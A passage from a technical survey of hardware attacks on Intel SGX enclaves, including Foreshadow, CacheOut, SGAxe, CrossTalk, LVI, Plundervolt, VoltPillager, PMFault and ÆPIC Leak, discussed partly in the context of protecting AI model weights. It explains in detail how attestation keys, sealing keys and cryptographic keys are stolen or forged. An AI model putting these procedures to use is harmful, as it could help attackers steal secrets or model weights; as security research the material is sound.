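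A stolen attestation key lets an attacker defeat remote attestation without attacking the customer's enclave. Suppose an AI company wants to send the decryption key for its model weights to an enclave on a rented server, and the server's operator has an attestation key from another machine. The operator runs an ordinary program in place of the enclave. When the company sends a challenge containing a fresh random number, the program creates a quote and signs it with the stolen key. The quote contains the enclave measurement the company expects, which is not secret, and a hash of a public key that the program generated. The company finds a valid signature, the right measurement and its random number in the reply, so it encrypts the decryption key to the program's public key. The operator can then decrypt the weights, whatever their size.

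The operator could also run the real enclave and place the fake one between it and the company. Each side would believe it had a secure connection to the other, while the operator read and altered everything they sent. Van Bulck and colleagues point out that an attacker can also fabricate the results of a computation, because a customer who trusts the quote has no reason to doubt them.

The anonymity of EPID, the attestation scheme in use at the time, made the damage much wider. According to *SGXPECTRE*, the final version of the paper by Chen, Chen and colleagues, Intel grouped machines by processor type and patch level, and a group could contain millions of machines. A single stolen key could therefore serve any number of fake enclaves, and nobody checking the quotes could tell them from genuine machines or from one another. A customer was at risk even if nobody had attacked the server it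 rented, because an attacker could use a key from any machine in an accepted group.

Intel can revoke a stolen key only if it learns of the theft. Foreshadow leaves no traces in ordinary logs, and a privileged attacker could alter the logs anyway. Revoking the whole group would block forged quotes, but it would also block every honest machine in the group. DCAP quotes are not anonymous, so a verifier may notice one machine's identity appearing in several places, but an attacker with a single stolen key can still impersonate that machine.

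An attacker who steals a sealing key can decrypt an enclave's stored data on any computer, change it and encrypt it again, and the enclave will accept the altered version as its own. If the developer chose to seal data to their own identity, one sealing key may cover several of their enclaves on the same machine. Neither SgxPectre nor Foreshadow can write to enclave memory, but the stolen keys let an attacker tamper with stored data and forge attestations.

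The original Foreshadow paper calls Foreshadow an implementation bug that does not undermine the design of SGX, according to a passage quoted by Anjuna, a company that helps customers use SGX. But in a 2019 article, the same researchers called the design brittle, because one failure of secrecy leads to a series of others. Both descriptions are fair. Intel could repair the bug, but its design relied on an enclave to protect the attestation key, with the same memory protection as any other enclave, so any later bug that exposed enclave memory could expose the key again.

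### Intel's repairs

Intel responded to SgxPectre with a microcode update that stops software outside an enclave from influencing jump predictions inside it. Chen and colleagues tried to mislead the predictor before the enclave started, while it was interrupted, and from the other thread of the same core. Their attempts worked only on unpatched machines. Retpoline, a popular software defence against Spectre, would not have been enough, because it replaces vulnerable jumps with function returns, and these processors could fall back on the shared table to predict returns as well.

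Foreshadow needed a different update. The processor now flushes the first-level cache whenever an enclave exits, whether normally or because of an interrupt. It also flushes the cache after the instructions that move enclave pages in and out, so a malicious operating system can't use them to leave pages of its choice in the cache.

An enclave's data still has to be in the cache while the enclave runs. If hyperthreading is on, a second thread can share the core and its cache during that time. Weisse and colleagues had carried out Foreshadow from such a thread before the update, but they had not yet repeated the attack on patched machines when they published their report, so they could not confirm whether SGX remained vulnerable with hyperthreading on.

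Intel lets those who rely on attestation decide whether to accept machines with hyperthreading on, and quotes now include the setting so that the verifier can refuse them. The setting also affects the keys the processor derives, so an enclave that sealed data with hyperthreading off cannot unseal it with hyperthreading on. Turning hyperthreading off is more practical in a data centre, where staff can change the setting on every server, than on home computers. Weisse and colleagues doubted that many ordinary users would turn off, in their computer's start-up settings, a feature that Intel had advertised as improving performance by up to 30%.

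The updates could not make the stolen keys secret again, so Intel also had to replace them. Chen and colleagues traced how SGX's keys depend on one another and found two that neither attack could reach, the root provisioning key and the root seal key. The processor uses these to derive other keys but never copies them into enclave memory. The derivation includes the microcode version, so a patched processor gets new sealing keys that an attacker cannot derive by reinstalling the old microcode. The machine then obtains a new attestation key from Intel. This process is the basis of TCB recovery. Anjuna reports that after Foreshadow, Intel raised the security version number and invalidated the old EPID group.

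An old attestation key still produces valid signatures, but only for its old group. When Chen and colleagues examined Intel's attestation service, it marked quotes from an old group as out of date and let the enclave's developer decide whether to trust them. They argued that developers should always reject these quotes, because they might come from a program that isn't an enclave. A company that accepted out-of-date machines to avoid turning customers away would also accept any quote forged with a key stolen from one of those machines.

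Even after an update brings new keys, an attacker who took an old sealing key can still decrypt anything the enclave sealed with it. The attacker can also forge data in the old format, which the patched enclave may accept because SGX lets it derive older keys to read its earlier files. A careful developer therefore has to install the update and replace every secret that an unpatched machine held.

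Intel planned to fix L1 Terminal Fault in the hardware of later processors. WordDisk, a copy of Wikipedia, quotes Intel as saying the changes would begin with its Cascade Lake server processors and new PC processors due in late 2018. Later attacks of the same kind took enclave data from other buffers in the processor.

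## Leaks through buffers inside the processor, from ZombieLoad to SGAxe

After Foreshadow, Intel stopped attackers from reading the first-level cache directly. Data also passes through several smaller buffers on its way into and out of that cache, and in 2019 and 2020 researchers found that these leaked too. Intel fixed each leak it learned of, usually by emptying a buffer at certain times or blocking one way of reading it, but several later attacks worked on machines with all the earlier fixes.

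### Leftovers from other programs

When a program reads data that is not in the first-level cache, a line fill buffer tracks the request and receives the data, so the cache can keep serving other requests. A core has about a dozen of these buffers, each the size of a 64-byte cache line. A store buffer holds written values that have not yet reached the cache, and load ports hold values on their way to the registers.

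All software running on a core uses the same buffers, and old data stays in them until something overwrites it. Sometimes a read, or load, cannot finish normally because it causes a page fault or needs help from microcode, for example to update a bit in the page tables. Ragab, Milburn and colleagues explain in *CROSSTALK* that when Intel processors abort such a load, they may transiently pass whatever is in the buffer to the instructions that follow. That data can come from another program, the operating system or an enclave. The attacker then recovers it by timing the cache, as in Foreshadow.

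Two attacks published in 2019 used this flaw. RIDL (Rogue In-Flight Data Load), from a group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, mainly used loads that cause page faults. *ZombieLoad* (Schwarz, Lipp and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to loads that need help from microcode, and used it to read secrets that an enclave was loading on the other thread of the same core. An ordinary program could use either method against other programs on its core.

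The attacker had little control over which data leaked. In *CacheOut and SGAxe*, van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues compare these attacks to drinking from a fire hose, because the attacker got whatever data was passing through at the time. To pick out a secret, the attacker had to know how it began or ended, or average many samples while the victim used it repeatedly.

Intel named this class of flaws Microarchitectural Data Sampling (MDS). For existing processors, it issued microcode that made an existing instruction, VERW, also overwrite the buffers. Operating systems now run this instruction when a core switches between programs, and the microcode clears the buffers when an enclave exits. On affected chips, a remote user can also require hyperthreading to be off. Newer processors, such as the Whiskey Lake laptop chips of 2019, have hardware changes instead.

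Those newer chips still leaked data through Intel's Transactional Synchronization Extensions (TSX), which let a program group instructions into a transaction so that either all of them take effect or none do. If a transaction aborts partway through, a load already under way can continue transiently with leftover data from a line fill buffer. In November 2019 Intel released updates that let operating systems switch TSX off. To protect enclaves, Intel also made the processor abort any transaction on one thread of a core while an enclave was running on the other.

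### CacheOut

With these updates, an aborted load could still read the buffers, so the protection depended on the processor overwriting the victim's data before an attacker's program ran. In *CacheOut*, van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues (2020) found a way to put that data back into a buffer after the processor had overwritten it.

Van Schaik and colleagues leaked data by deliberately causing cache evictions. To make room, the first-level cache evicts an older line, and if a program has changed that line, the processor must write it back towards main memory. On the way, the line can pass through a line fill buffer, along a path that Intel had not documented. The RIDL researchers had suspected that this path existed, and the ZombieLoad researchers had measured a leak of about 0.1 bytes per second on patched machines, which they considered negligible. With deliberate evictions, the leak reached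 a peak of 2.85 kilobytes per second, almost 30,000 times as much.

The attack on data that the victim has written goes like this:

1. The victim writes a secret, which stays in the first-level cache.
2. The core switches to the attacker's program. The operating system overwrites the buffers but leaves the cache as it is.
3. The attacker reads several of its own addresses that compete with the secret for space in the cache. The processor evicts the secret, which passes into a line fill buffer.
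4. The attacker aborts a transaction and reads the secret from the buffer.

If the victim has only read the secret, evicting it does not send it through the buffer, because the processor has nothing to write back. The attacker instead evicts the secret before the victim reads it again. That read has to fetch the secret through a line fill buffer, which the attacker samples from the core's other thread. This version needs hyperthreading, but the version for written data works without it, at up to about 81 bytes per second.

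Evictions also let the attacker choose what to steal. The first-level cache has 64 sets of eight lines, and the address of a piece of data determines its set, so the attacker selects a line by filling the matching set. Earlier attacks through TSX could read only the first 8 bytes of each line. Van Schaik and colleagues found that other loads in the same transaction could direct the read to any of the line's 64 bytes. The attacker can therefore choose any position within a 4-kilobyte page and put the stolen bytes in the right order.

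Intel's fix made the attack faster in some cases. Any program can run VERW, so the attackers used it to clear unrelated data from the buffers just before an eviction. This raised the leak rate from 343 to 2,434 bytes per second when they sampled data written by a victim on the other thread.

The researchers also stole the weights of a small neural network, though from an ordinary program, not an enclave. The program used the popular FANN library to classify text by language, and its network had 376 four-byte weights. An attacker's program on the other thread of the core sampled data for 40 seconds on average and recovered 95.2% of the weights correctly, or about 36 bytes of correct weights per second. From a separate virtual machine, the attack took 377 seconds and recovered 94% of the weights correctly.

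The attackers needed control over position to know which connection in the network each weight belonged to. They also had to clean up the data, because only 63% of the weights were correct when they took the value seen most often at each position. They did much better by using what they knew about the storage format and assuming that weights tend to be small numbers.

CacheOut reads the values themselves, so the fixed order of memory accesses that hides weights from page-fault and cache-timing attacks does not protect them from it. The fixed order may even help the attacker, who can work out in advance where in a page each weight will be.

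### Reading an enclave that is not running

For their attack on enclaves, van Schaik and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls the operating system. They used a laptop with a Core i7-8665U, a Whiskey Lake chip with hardware defences against Foreshadow and MDS, and installed Intel's latest microcode.

Like the Foreshadow researchers, the attackers brought an enclave's page into the first-level cache by moving it out of protected memory and back in. Intel's update for older chips flushes the cache after such a move, but on this chip the data evidently stayed, perhaps because a processor built to resist Foreshadow seemed not to need the flush. They also placed the page at a new physical location each time, so that copies of it filled the cache.

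Intel's rule against running transactions beside an enclave did not help either, because it applied only while the enclave was running, and the enclave's data was still in the cache afterwards. The attackers could wait until the processor allowed transactions again, then evict the data and read it. Switching TSX off would not have stopped them, because a malicious operating system can switch it back on.

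As a test, they put a 128-by-194-pixel picture of the Mona Lisa into an enclave. Each run took about eight minutes per page and recovered 36% of the image on average, at about 25 bytes per second. Five runs together recovered 71%. They then compared neighbouring pixels to choose among the possible values, and reconstructed the picture in about nine seconds. As with Foreshadow, the enclave did not need to run during the attack, so no software defence inside it could have helped.

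### SGAxe and Intel's attestation keys

The researchers next targeted the attestation key that Intel's quoting enclave keeps in an encrypted file. They first practised on a copy of the enclave that they had compiled from Intel's source code and signed themselves. They used page faults to stop the enclave just after it loaded its sealing key, and never let it continue. Then they repeatedly swapped the page containing the key out and back in, and read the key with CacheOut.

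This took about a minute and a half and left some 747,000 possible keys, because the attackers had seen more than one candidate for some bytes. They tried all the keys in five seconds, using the encrypted file's authentication tag to check each one. With the right sealing key, they decrypted the file and obtained the attestation key, but it was only a test key. Intel did not issue real attestation keys to Whiskey Lake laptops at the time, because a separate flaw let attackers read enclave data through the built-in graphics processor, which laptop owners could not switch off.

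In a follow-up attack, SGAxe, the researchers used an older desktop computer with a Coffee Lake Refresh processor and a separate graphics card. Intel's attestation service rated this machine fully updated and trustworthy. According to a passage by the researchers quoted in The Hacker News (2020), they recovered the sealing keys from Intel's production quoting enclave and used them to decrypt the machine's EPID attestation keys. Their website, *CacheOut*, adds that Intel's service accepted the quotes they forged with these keys. Intel had already revoked and replaced the keys stolen with Foreshadow two years before, but its repairs did not prevent another theft.

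To demonstrate this publicly, the team set up a Twitter bot that signed a quote for anything people tweeted at it, producing more than 100 quotes in two hours. The team gave all these quotes the same developer identity so that nobody could misuse them. According to van Schaik and colleagues, Intel's service kept trusting the key for a month after publication because users first had to install BIOS updates.

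Their slides also describe how an attacker could use such a key against Signal, the messaging service. Signal lets users back up their contacts under a short PIN, often four digits, and relies on an enclave to store a second secret and limit the number of guesses. Several servers hold copies of that secret. Someone with access to Signal's network, such as an insider, could use a stolen attestation key to add a fake server and request a copy from the others. Signal had added defences against Spectre to its enclave, but they do not stop CacheOut.

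Intel heard about CacheOut in October 2019 and rated its severity 6.5 out of 10, or "medium", which seems low for a flaw that exposed attestation keys. Intel released a microcode update against it in June 2020. It told van Schaik and colleagues that the update adjusts the processor's internal timing so that evicted data no longer leaks through the buffer. Intel also had to carry out a TCB recovery to deal with SGAxe.

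The Linux kernel documentation describes another group of flaws, in how processors communicate with attached devices, that can move stale data into the line fill buffers. An attacker can then read this data with any transient-execution attack that still works on the machine.

### CrossTalk

RIDL, ZombieLoad and CacheOut all require the attacker to run on the same core as the victim. CrossTalk, disclosed together with SGAxe in June 2020, showed that some data also leaks between cores, so giving each cloud customer separate cores may not be enough to prevent such attacks.

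Some instructions need data from outside the core, such as the processor's model name or a number from the chip's random number generator. The data passes through a staging buffer that all the cores share, then through a line fill buffer in the core that requested it. Ragab and colleagues discovered this by reading the first part of the model name on one core and the second part on another. When they sampled the second core's line fill buffer, they found both parts.

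An attacker can therefore run a harmless instruction of this kind to bring the staging buffer's contents into the attacker's own core, then read them there with an MDS attack. This does not expose the victim's memory or registers, and most of what passes through the staging buffer is not secret. The main exception is random numbers. They matter especially for enclaves, which cannot trust the operating system for randomness and depend on the processor's own instructions instead.

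Ragab and colleagues used the leak to steal a private key for ECDSA, which needs a fresh secret number, k, for each signature. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The first depends only on k, and the second is

s = (z + r × p) / k

where z comes from a hash of the message and p is the private key. (The arithmetic is modulo a fixed public number.) Anyone with the message and the signature knows r, s and z, so a person who also learns k can calculate the private key:

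p = (s × k − z) / r

In Intel's cryptographic library, an enclave builds k from eight 32-bit random numbers. The attackers controlled the operating system, so they could use page faults and SGX-Step to hold the enclave for a millisecond after it fetched each number, while a program on another core sampled the staging buffer. They then tried each sequence of eight numbers they had seen and checked whether the resulting key reproduced the signature. On a Core i7-7700K with hyperthreading off, they recovered the key from a single signature in 92 of 100 attempts.

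The leak needs only an ordinary program on any core of the same processor, but the attackers also used their control of the operating system to slow the enclave down. Otherwise, it would have fetched the numbers faster than they could read them.

The flaw affected Intel's desktop and laptop processors and its Xeon chips for small servers, but not its larger server chips. The larger chips did not yet support SGX, so cloud companies offered it on the affected ones. Microsoft's Azure, for instance, appeared to use a vulnerable Xeon E-2288G for its SGX preview.

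Intel's microcode locks the memory bus before a secret enters the staging buffer and unlocks it after clearing the buffer. Overwriting the buffer when a core switches programs would not have worked, because another core can read it while the enclave is still receiving its random number. Locking the bus can slow the whole machine, so Intel applied the fix to only three instructions, two that return random numbers and one that gives an enclave its keys, including sealing keys. On the researchers' test machine, the time to fetch a random number rose from 433 processor cycles to 5,212. An operating system can switch the protection off for other software, but it stays on whenever an enclave is running.

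Developers can also protect signing keys by calculating k from the private key as well as from random numbers, as some libraries such as OpenSSL do. An attacker who learns only the random numbers then cannot work out k.

### Load Value Injection

Clearing the buffers when an enclave exits doesn't stop an attack that takes place while the enclave is running. In *LVI*, Van Bulck, Moghimi and colleagues reversed the earlier attacks, in which the attacker's own load faulted and received the enclave's data. They caused a load inside the enclave to fault and receive the attacker's data. Intel's *Load Value Injection* confirms that an attacker may be able to choose the data such a load receives.

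Suppose an enclave function accepts a number from its caller and copies it into enclave memory. It then reads a stored address, fetches the value at that address and uses the value to look up an entry in a table. The attacker calls the function with the address of a secret as the number, and the copying leaves this number in the store buffer. Before the function reads its stored address, the attacker changes the page tables so that the read will fault. When it faults, the processor transiently uses the leftover number as the stored address. The enclave's code then fetches the secret and looks up the corresponding table entry, which leaves a trace in the cache.

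An attacker can also inject a false return address to direct the enclave to any fragment of its own code, much as in SgxPectre. The defences against Spectre do not prevent this because it does not require misleading the jump predictor. The attacker must make the enclave's loads fault at the right moment, which is easiest for someone who controls the operating system. Van Bulck and colleagues thought the attack was possible outside SGX but generally much harder.

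Intel's newer processors supply a zero to the waiting instructions in place of leaked data, which prevents Meltdown and Foreshadow. But injecting a zero can also be harmful. AES with a 128-bit key combines a block of data with eleven round keys in turn, all derived from the main key. The attackers let an enclave use the first round key while decrypting a block, then withdrew access to the page that held the others. The processor transiently ran the remaining rounds with zeros as keys. Since those rounds no longer contain anything secret, anyone can reverse them to obtain the first round key, and from it the full AES key.

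Van Bulck and colleagues tried this with 100 keys on a Core i9-9900K, one of the newer chips. The attack took 26 seconds and almost 247,000 decryptions on average, and recovered the altered output with 97% accuracy. The researchers simplified the test by assuming the enclave would leak this output through another side channel.

They also found vulnerable code in the routine that Intel's quoting enclave uses to copy a finished quote to ordinary memory. In a test enclave with the same instructions, the processor accepted the injected address in 99,453 of 100,000 attempts. When they included the enclave's randomization of its memory layout, that fell to 776, which still leaked about 71 bytes per second. They did not repeat the attack on Intel's signed version, so SGAxe remains the stronger evidence that attackers could take the quoting enclave's keys on a patched machine.

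The researchers reported the problem in April 2019, and Intel asked them to keep it secret until March 2020 while it prepared a defence. Almost any load in an enclave might accept an injected value, so the full defence adds a barrier instruction after potentially every load to make the processor wait for the real value. Compilers also have to replace some common instructions that contain a hidden load, including the one that returns from a function. Intel provided compiler tools for this, hardened its own enclaves and began another TCB recovery.

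In tests of prototype versions, the full defence made programs 2 to 19 times slower, depending on the program and on how the tools placed the barriers. An enclave that runs a neural network spends much of its time loading weights, so barriers could slow it considerably. Other developers had to rebuild their enclaves with the new tools, because a processor update does not add barriers to code already compiled. A customer who relies on attestation therefore needs to know how the developer built the enclave and whether the machine is up to date.

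## Plundervolt and other faults caused by low voltage

Load Value Injection gave an enclave false data, but only in instructions that the processor soon cancelled. In 2019, three teams found that they could cause lasting errors by lowering the processor's supply voltage. Their attacks make the enclave compute wrong results rather than reading its memory. The attacker then works out a secret from a wrong result or uses the error to change what the program does.

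### How low voltage causes errors

Each circuit in a processor has to finish its work before the next clock tick. Transistors switch more slowly at lower voltages, so if the voltage is too low for the clock speed, a long chain of them may not finish in time, and the processor carries on with a wrong value. Chip makers still keep the voltage close to the minimum because power use rises with the square of the voltage. Intel's Core processors also had an undocumented control that let the operating system lower the voltage further, which saves power and reduces heat.

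In *Plundervolt*, Murdock, Oswald and colleagues used this control to attack SGX. They assumed that the attacker controls the operating system but has no physical access to the machine. With the clock speed fixed, they lowered the voltage little by little until a test calculation gave a wrong answer. Small reductions had no effect and large ones froze the computer, but in a range between them a few instructions failed while everything else kept working. This range differed between chips of the same model and shifted with temperature, so an attacker has to find it for each machine. The attacker then lowers the voltage just before the enclave runs and restores it afterwards.

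The researchers tested nine chips with SGX, from the Skylake generation to Coffee Lake Refresh, and all were vulnerable. They could not cause errors in simple instructions such as addition, but they could in multiplication and AES instructions, probably because those circuits are more complex. In one case the processor multiplied 2,883,520 by 8 and got 6,290,944 instead of 23,068,160, because a single bit had flipped. Such errors were rare. On one chip, it took at least half a million repetitions to get one, and lowering the voltage enough to get one sooner crashed the machine. But when a given multiplication failed, it often gave the same wrong answer each time, so an attacker could predict it.

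### How one wrong signature reveals an RSA key

An RSA public key contains a number n, the product of two secret primes, p and q. Anyone who learns one of the primes can calculate the private key. To sign a message, a program raises a number derived from the message to a secret power and keeps the remainder after dividing by n. Many libraries make this about four times faster by calculating separately for p and q and combining the results. Cryptographers have known since 1997 that an error in only one of the two calculations reveals the key.

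Take p = 11 and q = 13, so that n = 143. Let the secret exponent be 103, the public exponent 7 and the message 5. The correct calculation goes like this:

- Divided by 11, 5^103 leaves a remainder of 4.
- Divided by 13, it leaves a remainder of 8.
- The only number below 143 with both remainders is 125, so the signature is 125.

Now suppose that low voltage flips a bit in the first half and turns the 4 into a 5. The only number with remainders 5 and 8 is 60, so the enclave outputs 60. Both signatures leave a remainder of 8 when divided by 13, so their difference must be a multiple of 13. It is not a multiple of 11, because those remainders differ. The greatest common divisor of the difference and n is therefore one of the secret primes:

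gcd(125 − 60, 143) = gcd(65, 143) = 13

The attacker can even do without the correct signature. Anyone can check a signature by raising it to the public exponent, which should give back the message. The wrong signature gives 60^7, which leaves a remainder of 135 instead of 5, and

gcd(135 − 5, 143) = gcd(130, 143) = 13

A computer can do this calculation almost instantly for keys of the size used in practice. Murdock and colleagues tried it on an enclave that used Intel's own cryptographic library. At first they kept the voltage low throughout the operation, and the results were useless, presumably because both halves were wrong. They then had another thread restore the voltage a third of the way through, and recovered a 2,048-bit private key from one faulty signature.

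Checking each signature before releasing it prevents this attack, and the mbed TLS library does this check by default. Intel could not easily add the check to its development kit, because the kit's signing functions did not receive the public key. Constant-time code does not prevent the attack, because the attacker does not observe timing or memory accesses.

### AES keys and SGX's own keys

When Murdock and colleagues lowered the voltage during AES encryption with a 128-bit key, a single bit sometimes flipped in one of the ten rounds. They needed an error in the eighth round and got one after about five tries. The remaining rounds spread the error across the whole block in a pattern that depends on the key, so comparing the faulty ciphertext with a correct one rules out almost every possible key. The search takes about 4 billion trial encryptions. Producing the fault and running the search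 took a couple of minutes in total.

The attacker needs a correct and a faulty encryption of the same data, which not every enclave provides. AES-GCM, a common way of using AES, should never encrypt the same data twice under the same settings, so the method does not apply to it directly.

Murdock and colleagues also caused faults in the instruction that gives an enclave its sealing key, making it return wrong keys. A wrong key does little harm when it only makes attestation or unsealing fail, but it might reveal something about the processor's root keys, which SgxPectre and Foreshadow could not reach. They left that analysis for later work and did not extract an attestation key, so this attack did less damage to SGX as a whole than Foreshadow or SGAxe.

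### Memory errors in correct code

Programs constantly multiply to calculate where data is stored and how much memory it needs. An enclave that requests memory for 2,883,520 items of 8 bytes each should get about 23 million bytes. If the multiplication fails as in the example above, it gets about 6 million and then writes past the end of that memory, overwriting whatever is stored there. Murdock and colleagues confirmed that this corrupts memory in a test enclave, although for convenience they put the wrong number into the program themselves.

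Plundervolt also produced real faults in another test, on an enclave that controls which developers' enclaves may run on a machine. The enclave looked up developers in a list and found each entry by multiplying its position by 33, the size of an entry. When the multiplication went wrong, the result pointed to ordinary memory far outside the enclave, where the attackers had placed a false entry approving themselves. The enclave read that entry and accepted it. An exploitable error almost always occurred within 100 calls. But the list had to have about 530,000 entries for the multiplication to fail reliably, and the test program revealed which entry it was checking. An attacker would normally have to learn that through a side channel such as page faults.

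Developers cannot easily guard against this by hand. Even a minimal enclave built with Intel's kit contained 23 multiplications in its supporting code, and one built with Microsoft's Open Enclave contained 203. Murdock and colleagues warn that checking every product would add a lot of overhead to machine-learning code, which multiplies constantly. An error in a neural network's multiplications would change its output but not directly reveal its weights. That still matters to anyone relying on an enclave to run a safety test correctly, because attestation would show the right code even when that code produced the wrong result.

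### Why encrypted memory does not help

Before Plundervolt, the only known way to cause such faults on Intel processors from software was Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory chips by accessing neighbouring rows very rapidly. SGX could withstand it because the original design stored an integrity code with the encrypted data. If a bit changed in memory, the integrity check failed and the processor halted the machine.

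Plundervolt causes an error inside the processor core. The multiplier produces a wrong number, which the processor then encrypts and stores with a valid integrity code. When the enclave reads the number back, the integrity check passes because the number has not changed since the processor stored it.

### Intel's fix

Murdock and colleagues reported the problem in June 2019. Intel (2019) credits two other teams that reported it independently that August. One of them, from Darmstadt and Irvine, supplied a working demonstration of its attack, V0LTpwn, which also corrupted enclave computations by controlling the voltage through software. Intel rated the flaw's severity 7.9 out of 10 and listed its sixth- to tenth-generation Core processors as affected, along with Xeon chips for small servers.

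Restoring the normal voltage whenever an enclave starts would not have been enough. All the cores share one supply, so a program on another core could lower the voltage again while the enclave was running. A fixed minimum voltage would also have been hard to choose, since the safe level depends on the individual chip and its speed, temperature and age.

Intel instead used a BIOS update to lock the voltage to its default settings and a microcode update to include the state of the lock in attestation. As with hyperthreading, the setting also affects the keys the processor derives, and the verifier decides whether to accept a machine whose voltage is not locked. Intel's table of attestation responses gives such a machine the status "ConfigurationNeeded".

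The fix was not promptly available for every machine. Intel says in its advice to users that it cannot control when computer makers release BIOS updates. It also says it knows of no real-world use of the attack.

### VoltPillager

The voltage control in the processor only sends requests. A separate chip on the motherboard, the voltage regulator, supplies the power. Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues (2020), in *VoltPillager*, bypassed the processor's control by sending their own commands to the regulator. The regulator cannot tell who sent a command, because the connection has no authentication. Their device cost about $30 and needed two wires attached to the motherboard. (They ruined one motherboard along the way by short-circuiting the connection.)

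On a computer with Intel's voltage control switched off, the researchers recovered an RSA key from an enclave, as Plundervolt had done before the fix. On another computer, they attacked an unmodified sample enclave from Microsoft that encrypts files. Producing a usable fault took less than 15 seconds, and calculating the AES key took another two minutes.

Direct access to the regulator also allowed shorter and more precise drops in voltage. The researchers made a multiplication fail within 1,680 repetitions, where Plundervolt had needed hundreds of thousands. They also found a new kind of error, in which a value the program had just written seemed to arrive late, so the next instruction still used the old one. In a test enclave, this caused a program to bypass its own limit on how much data to write. The researchers later reproduced the effect through the software control on an unpatched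 laptop.

In 2020, after Intel had announced its fix, the newest BIOS on two of three test computers still let software lower the voltage. This shows why customers cannot rely on the machine's owner having installed the latest update.

Intel heard about VoltPillager in March 2020 and replied in May that "opening the case and tampering of internal hardware" was outside SGX's threat model, so it would not address the issue further. Chen and colleagues objected that cloud companies had promoted SGX as protection against insiders. They doubted that authenticating the commands sent to the voltage regulator would help much, since an attacker could replace the regulator. A more promising defence is a circuit inside the processor, like those in smartcards, that stops the machine when the voltage drops too far.

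### PMFault

In its answer, Intel assumed that someone has to open the case to reach the voltage regulator. In *PMFault*, Chen and Oswald (2023) reached it through software on a server. Servers usually have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff monitor and restart the machine remotely, even if its main processor has crashed. On the Supermicro board they studied, this controller could also send commands to the regulator.

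An attacker with administrator rights on the server could use the operating system to send commands to the regulator through the controller. The attacker could also install altered firmware on the controller from the operating system, because the board did not properly verify updates. Neither method required the controller's password, but an insider who had it could also install the firmware over the network.

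Chen and Oswald attacked RSA signatures in an enclave on a Xeon E3-1220 v6. They ran 253 tests in about nine hours. Of these, 194 produced errors and 66 revealed the private key. They also permanently destroyed two processors by briefly raising the voltage to nearly twice the maximum, and then stopped, citing environmental and financial reasons.

Two other Supermicro boards of the same generation crashed when the researchers lowered the voltage, which suggests that the attack would work on them too. On an ASRock board, they could cut the processor's power but not yet control the voltage precisely. A newer Supermicro board with two Xeon Gold 6330 processors resisted the attack because its controller accepted only signed firmware and blocked commands to the regulator. Supermicro had added these defences before it heard of PMFault.

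The researchers reported PMFault to Intel and Supermicro in April 2022. Supermicro acknowledged the problem and said it was looking into fixes for the older boards. Intel checked its own server motherboards, found that they were not vulnerable, and did not comment on what PMFault meant for SGX.

Customers cannot use attestation to tell a vulnerable board from a safe one. Attestation shows whether the processor's own voltage control is off, but not whether a management controller can reach the regulator or what firmware that controller is running. Someone could therefore alter the firmware while a server is being shipped, and attestation would still succeed. Chen and Oswald add that plug-in cards, including graphics cards, may connect to the same wiring, so a compromised card might also be able to change the voltage. They recommend that Intel add protection inside the processor package, either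 by monitoring the incoming voltage or by moving the regulator there. Until then, customers have to ask a host which motherboard it uses and trust the answer.

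## ÆPIC Leak and Downfall on server processors

Most of the attacks described so far ran on desktop and laptop chips or on Xeons for small servers. In 2021 Intel brought SGX to large servers with its third-generation Xeon Scalable processors, code-named Ice Lake, which had hardware fixes for Foreshadow and for the buffer leaks of 2019. Researchers soon found two more attacks that worked on those processors. In ÆPIC Leak (2022), the attacker reads enclave data directly from unused parts of the interrupt controller's registers. Downfall (2023) is a transient-execution attack on a buffer that no earlier fix had cleared.

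### Old data in the interrupt controller

Each hardware thread has its own interrupt controller, the local APIC, which handles signals such as timer interrupts. In the APIC's older mode, the operating system controls it by reading and writing a 4-kilobyte range of addresses. Every register in this range has a 16-byte slot, but only the first 4 bytes have a defined meaning. Intel says software should not access the other 12. On most processors, an operating system that reads them gets all zeros or all ones, or the machine hangs. Borrello, Kogler and colleagues found in *ÆPIC Leak* that on Ice Lake chips, it gets data that other software has recently used, including data from enclaves.

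The data seems to come from the superqueue, a buffer between a core's second-level cache and the last-level cache that all the cores share. The APIC apparently returns data through an entry in this queue. It writes the 4 valid bytes and leaves the other 12 unchanged, so they still hold part of the data that passed through earlier. The researchers could not observe the queue directly, so they identified it by ruling out the other caches and buffers one at a time.

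ÆPIC Leak is a design bug, not a side channel. In Foreshadow or CacheOut, the processor cancels the instructions that handle the secret, and the attacker has to infer each byte from the timing of later reads. In ÆPIC Leak, the attacker executes a normal read and the processor returns the secret. Every value is therefore real data, and the attacker only has to work out where it came from. The researchers' website, *ÆPIC Leak*, compares the bug to a program reading uninitialised memory.

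The researchers who found ÆPIC Leak had been looking for a bug of this kind. When they sorted known processor flaws into the categories that programmers use for software bugs, most categories contained both transient-execution flaws and flaws that software could observe directly. CrossTalk, a transient-execution flaw that exposed leftover data in a partly filled buffer, had no directly observable counterpart. To look for one, they read through the addresses reserved for devices, page by page, while a program on the core's other thread filled the caches with known values. The scan took three to four hours and found the leak in the APIC.

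### Why the attack needs root

Only the operating system or the hypervisor can read the APIC's address range, so an attacker needs administrator rights ("root" on Linux). Someone with those rights can already read ordinary programs' memory, so the bug matters mainly for enclaves.

The attack normally fails from inside a virtual machine, even if the attacker has root there, because hypervisors don't give virtual machines access to the real APIC. They either intercept the reads and imitate the controller in software, or let the processor simulate one using ordinary memory pages. Borrello and colleagues confirmed that the attack does not work through the simulated version and found no hypervisor that exposed the real one. A cloud customer therefore can't use ÆPIC Leak against another customer, but the cloud company can use it against any customer's enclave.

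### Steering enclave data into the queue

An attacker who only reads the registers gets whatever data is passing through the superqueue. To leak a chosen page, the researchers repeatedly moved it out of the enclave's protected memory and back, as Foreshadow and CacheOut had done. Each move sends the decrypted page through the caches and the superqueue, even if the enclave is not running. The researchers built this into Linux's SGX driver, which let them target any enclave on the machine, including Intel's own.

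The researchers targeted a cache line within the page using a method they call Cache Line Freezing. A program on the core's other thread keeps reading zeros from 256 other pages, always at the same position in the page as the target line. This keeps the secret in the queue longer instead of overwriting it. Ice Lake seems to handle a line of zeros by noting that the line is empty, without writing the zeros into the queue entry, so the entry stays in use and keeps its old data. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits the researchers' finding that the effect disappeared when they filled the pages with other values.

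The readings also contain unrelated data, some of it from the attack itself. To filter it out, the researchers read the same position in a different enclave page and discarded values that were about equally common in both sets of readings. The most common remaining value was probably the secret.

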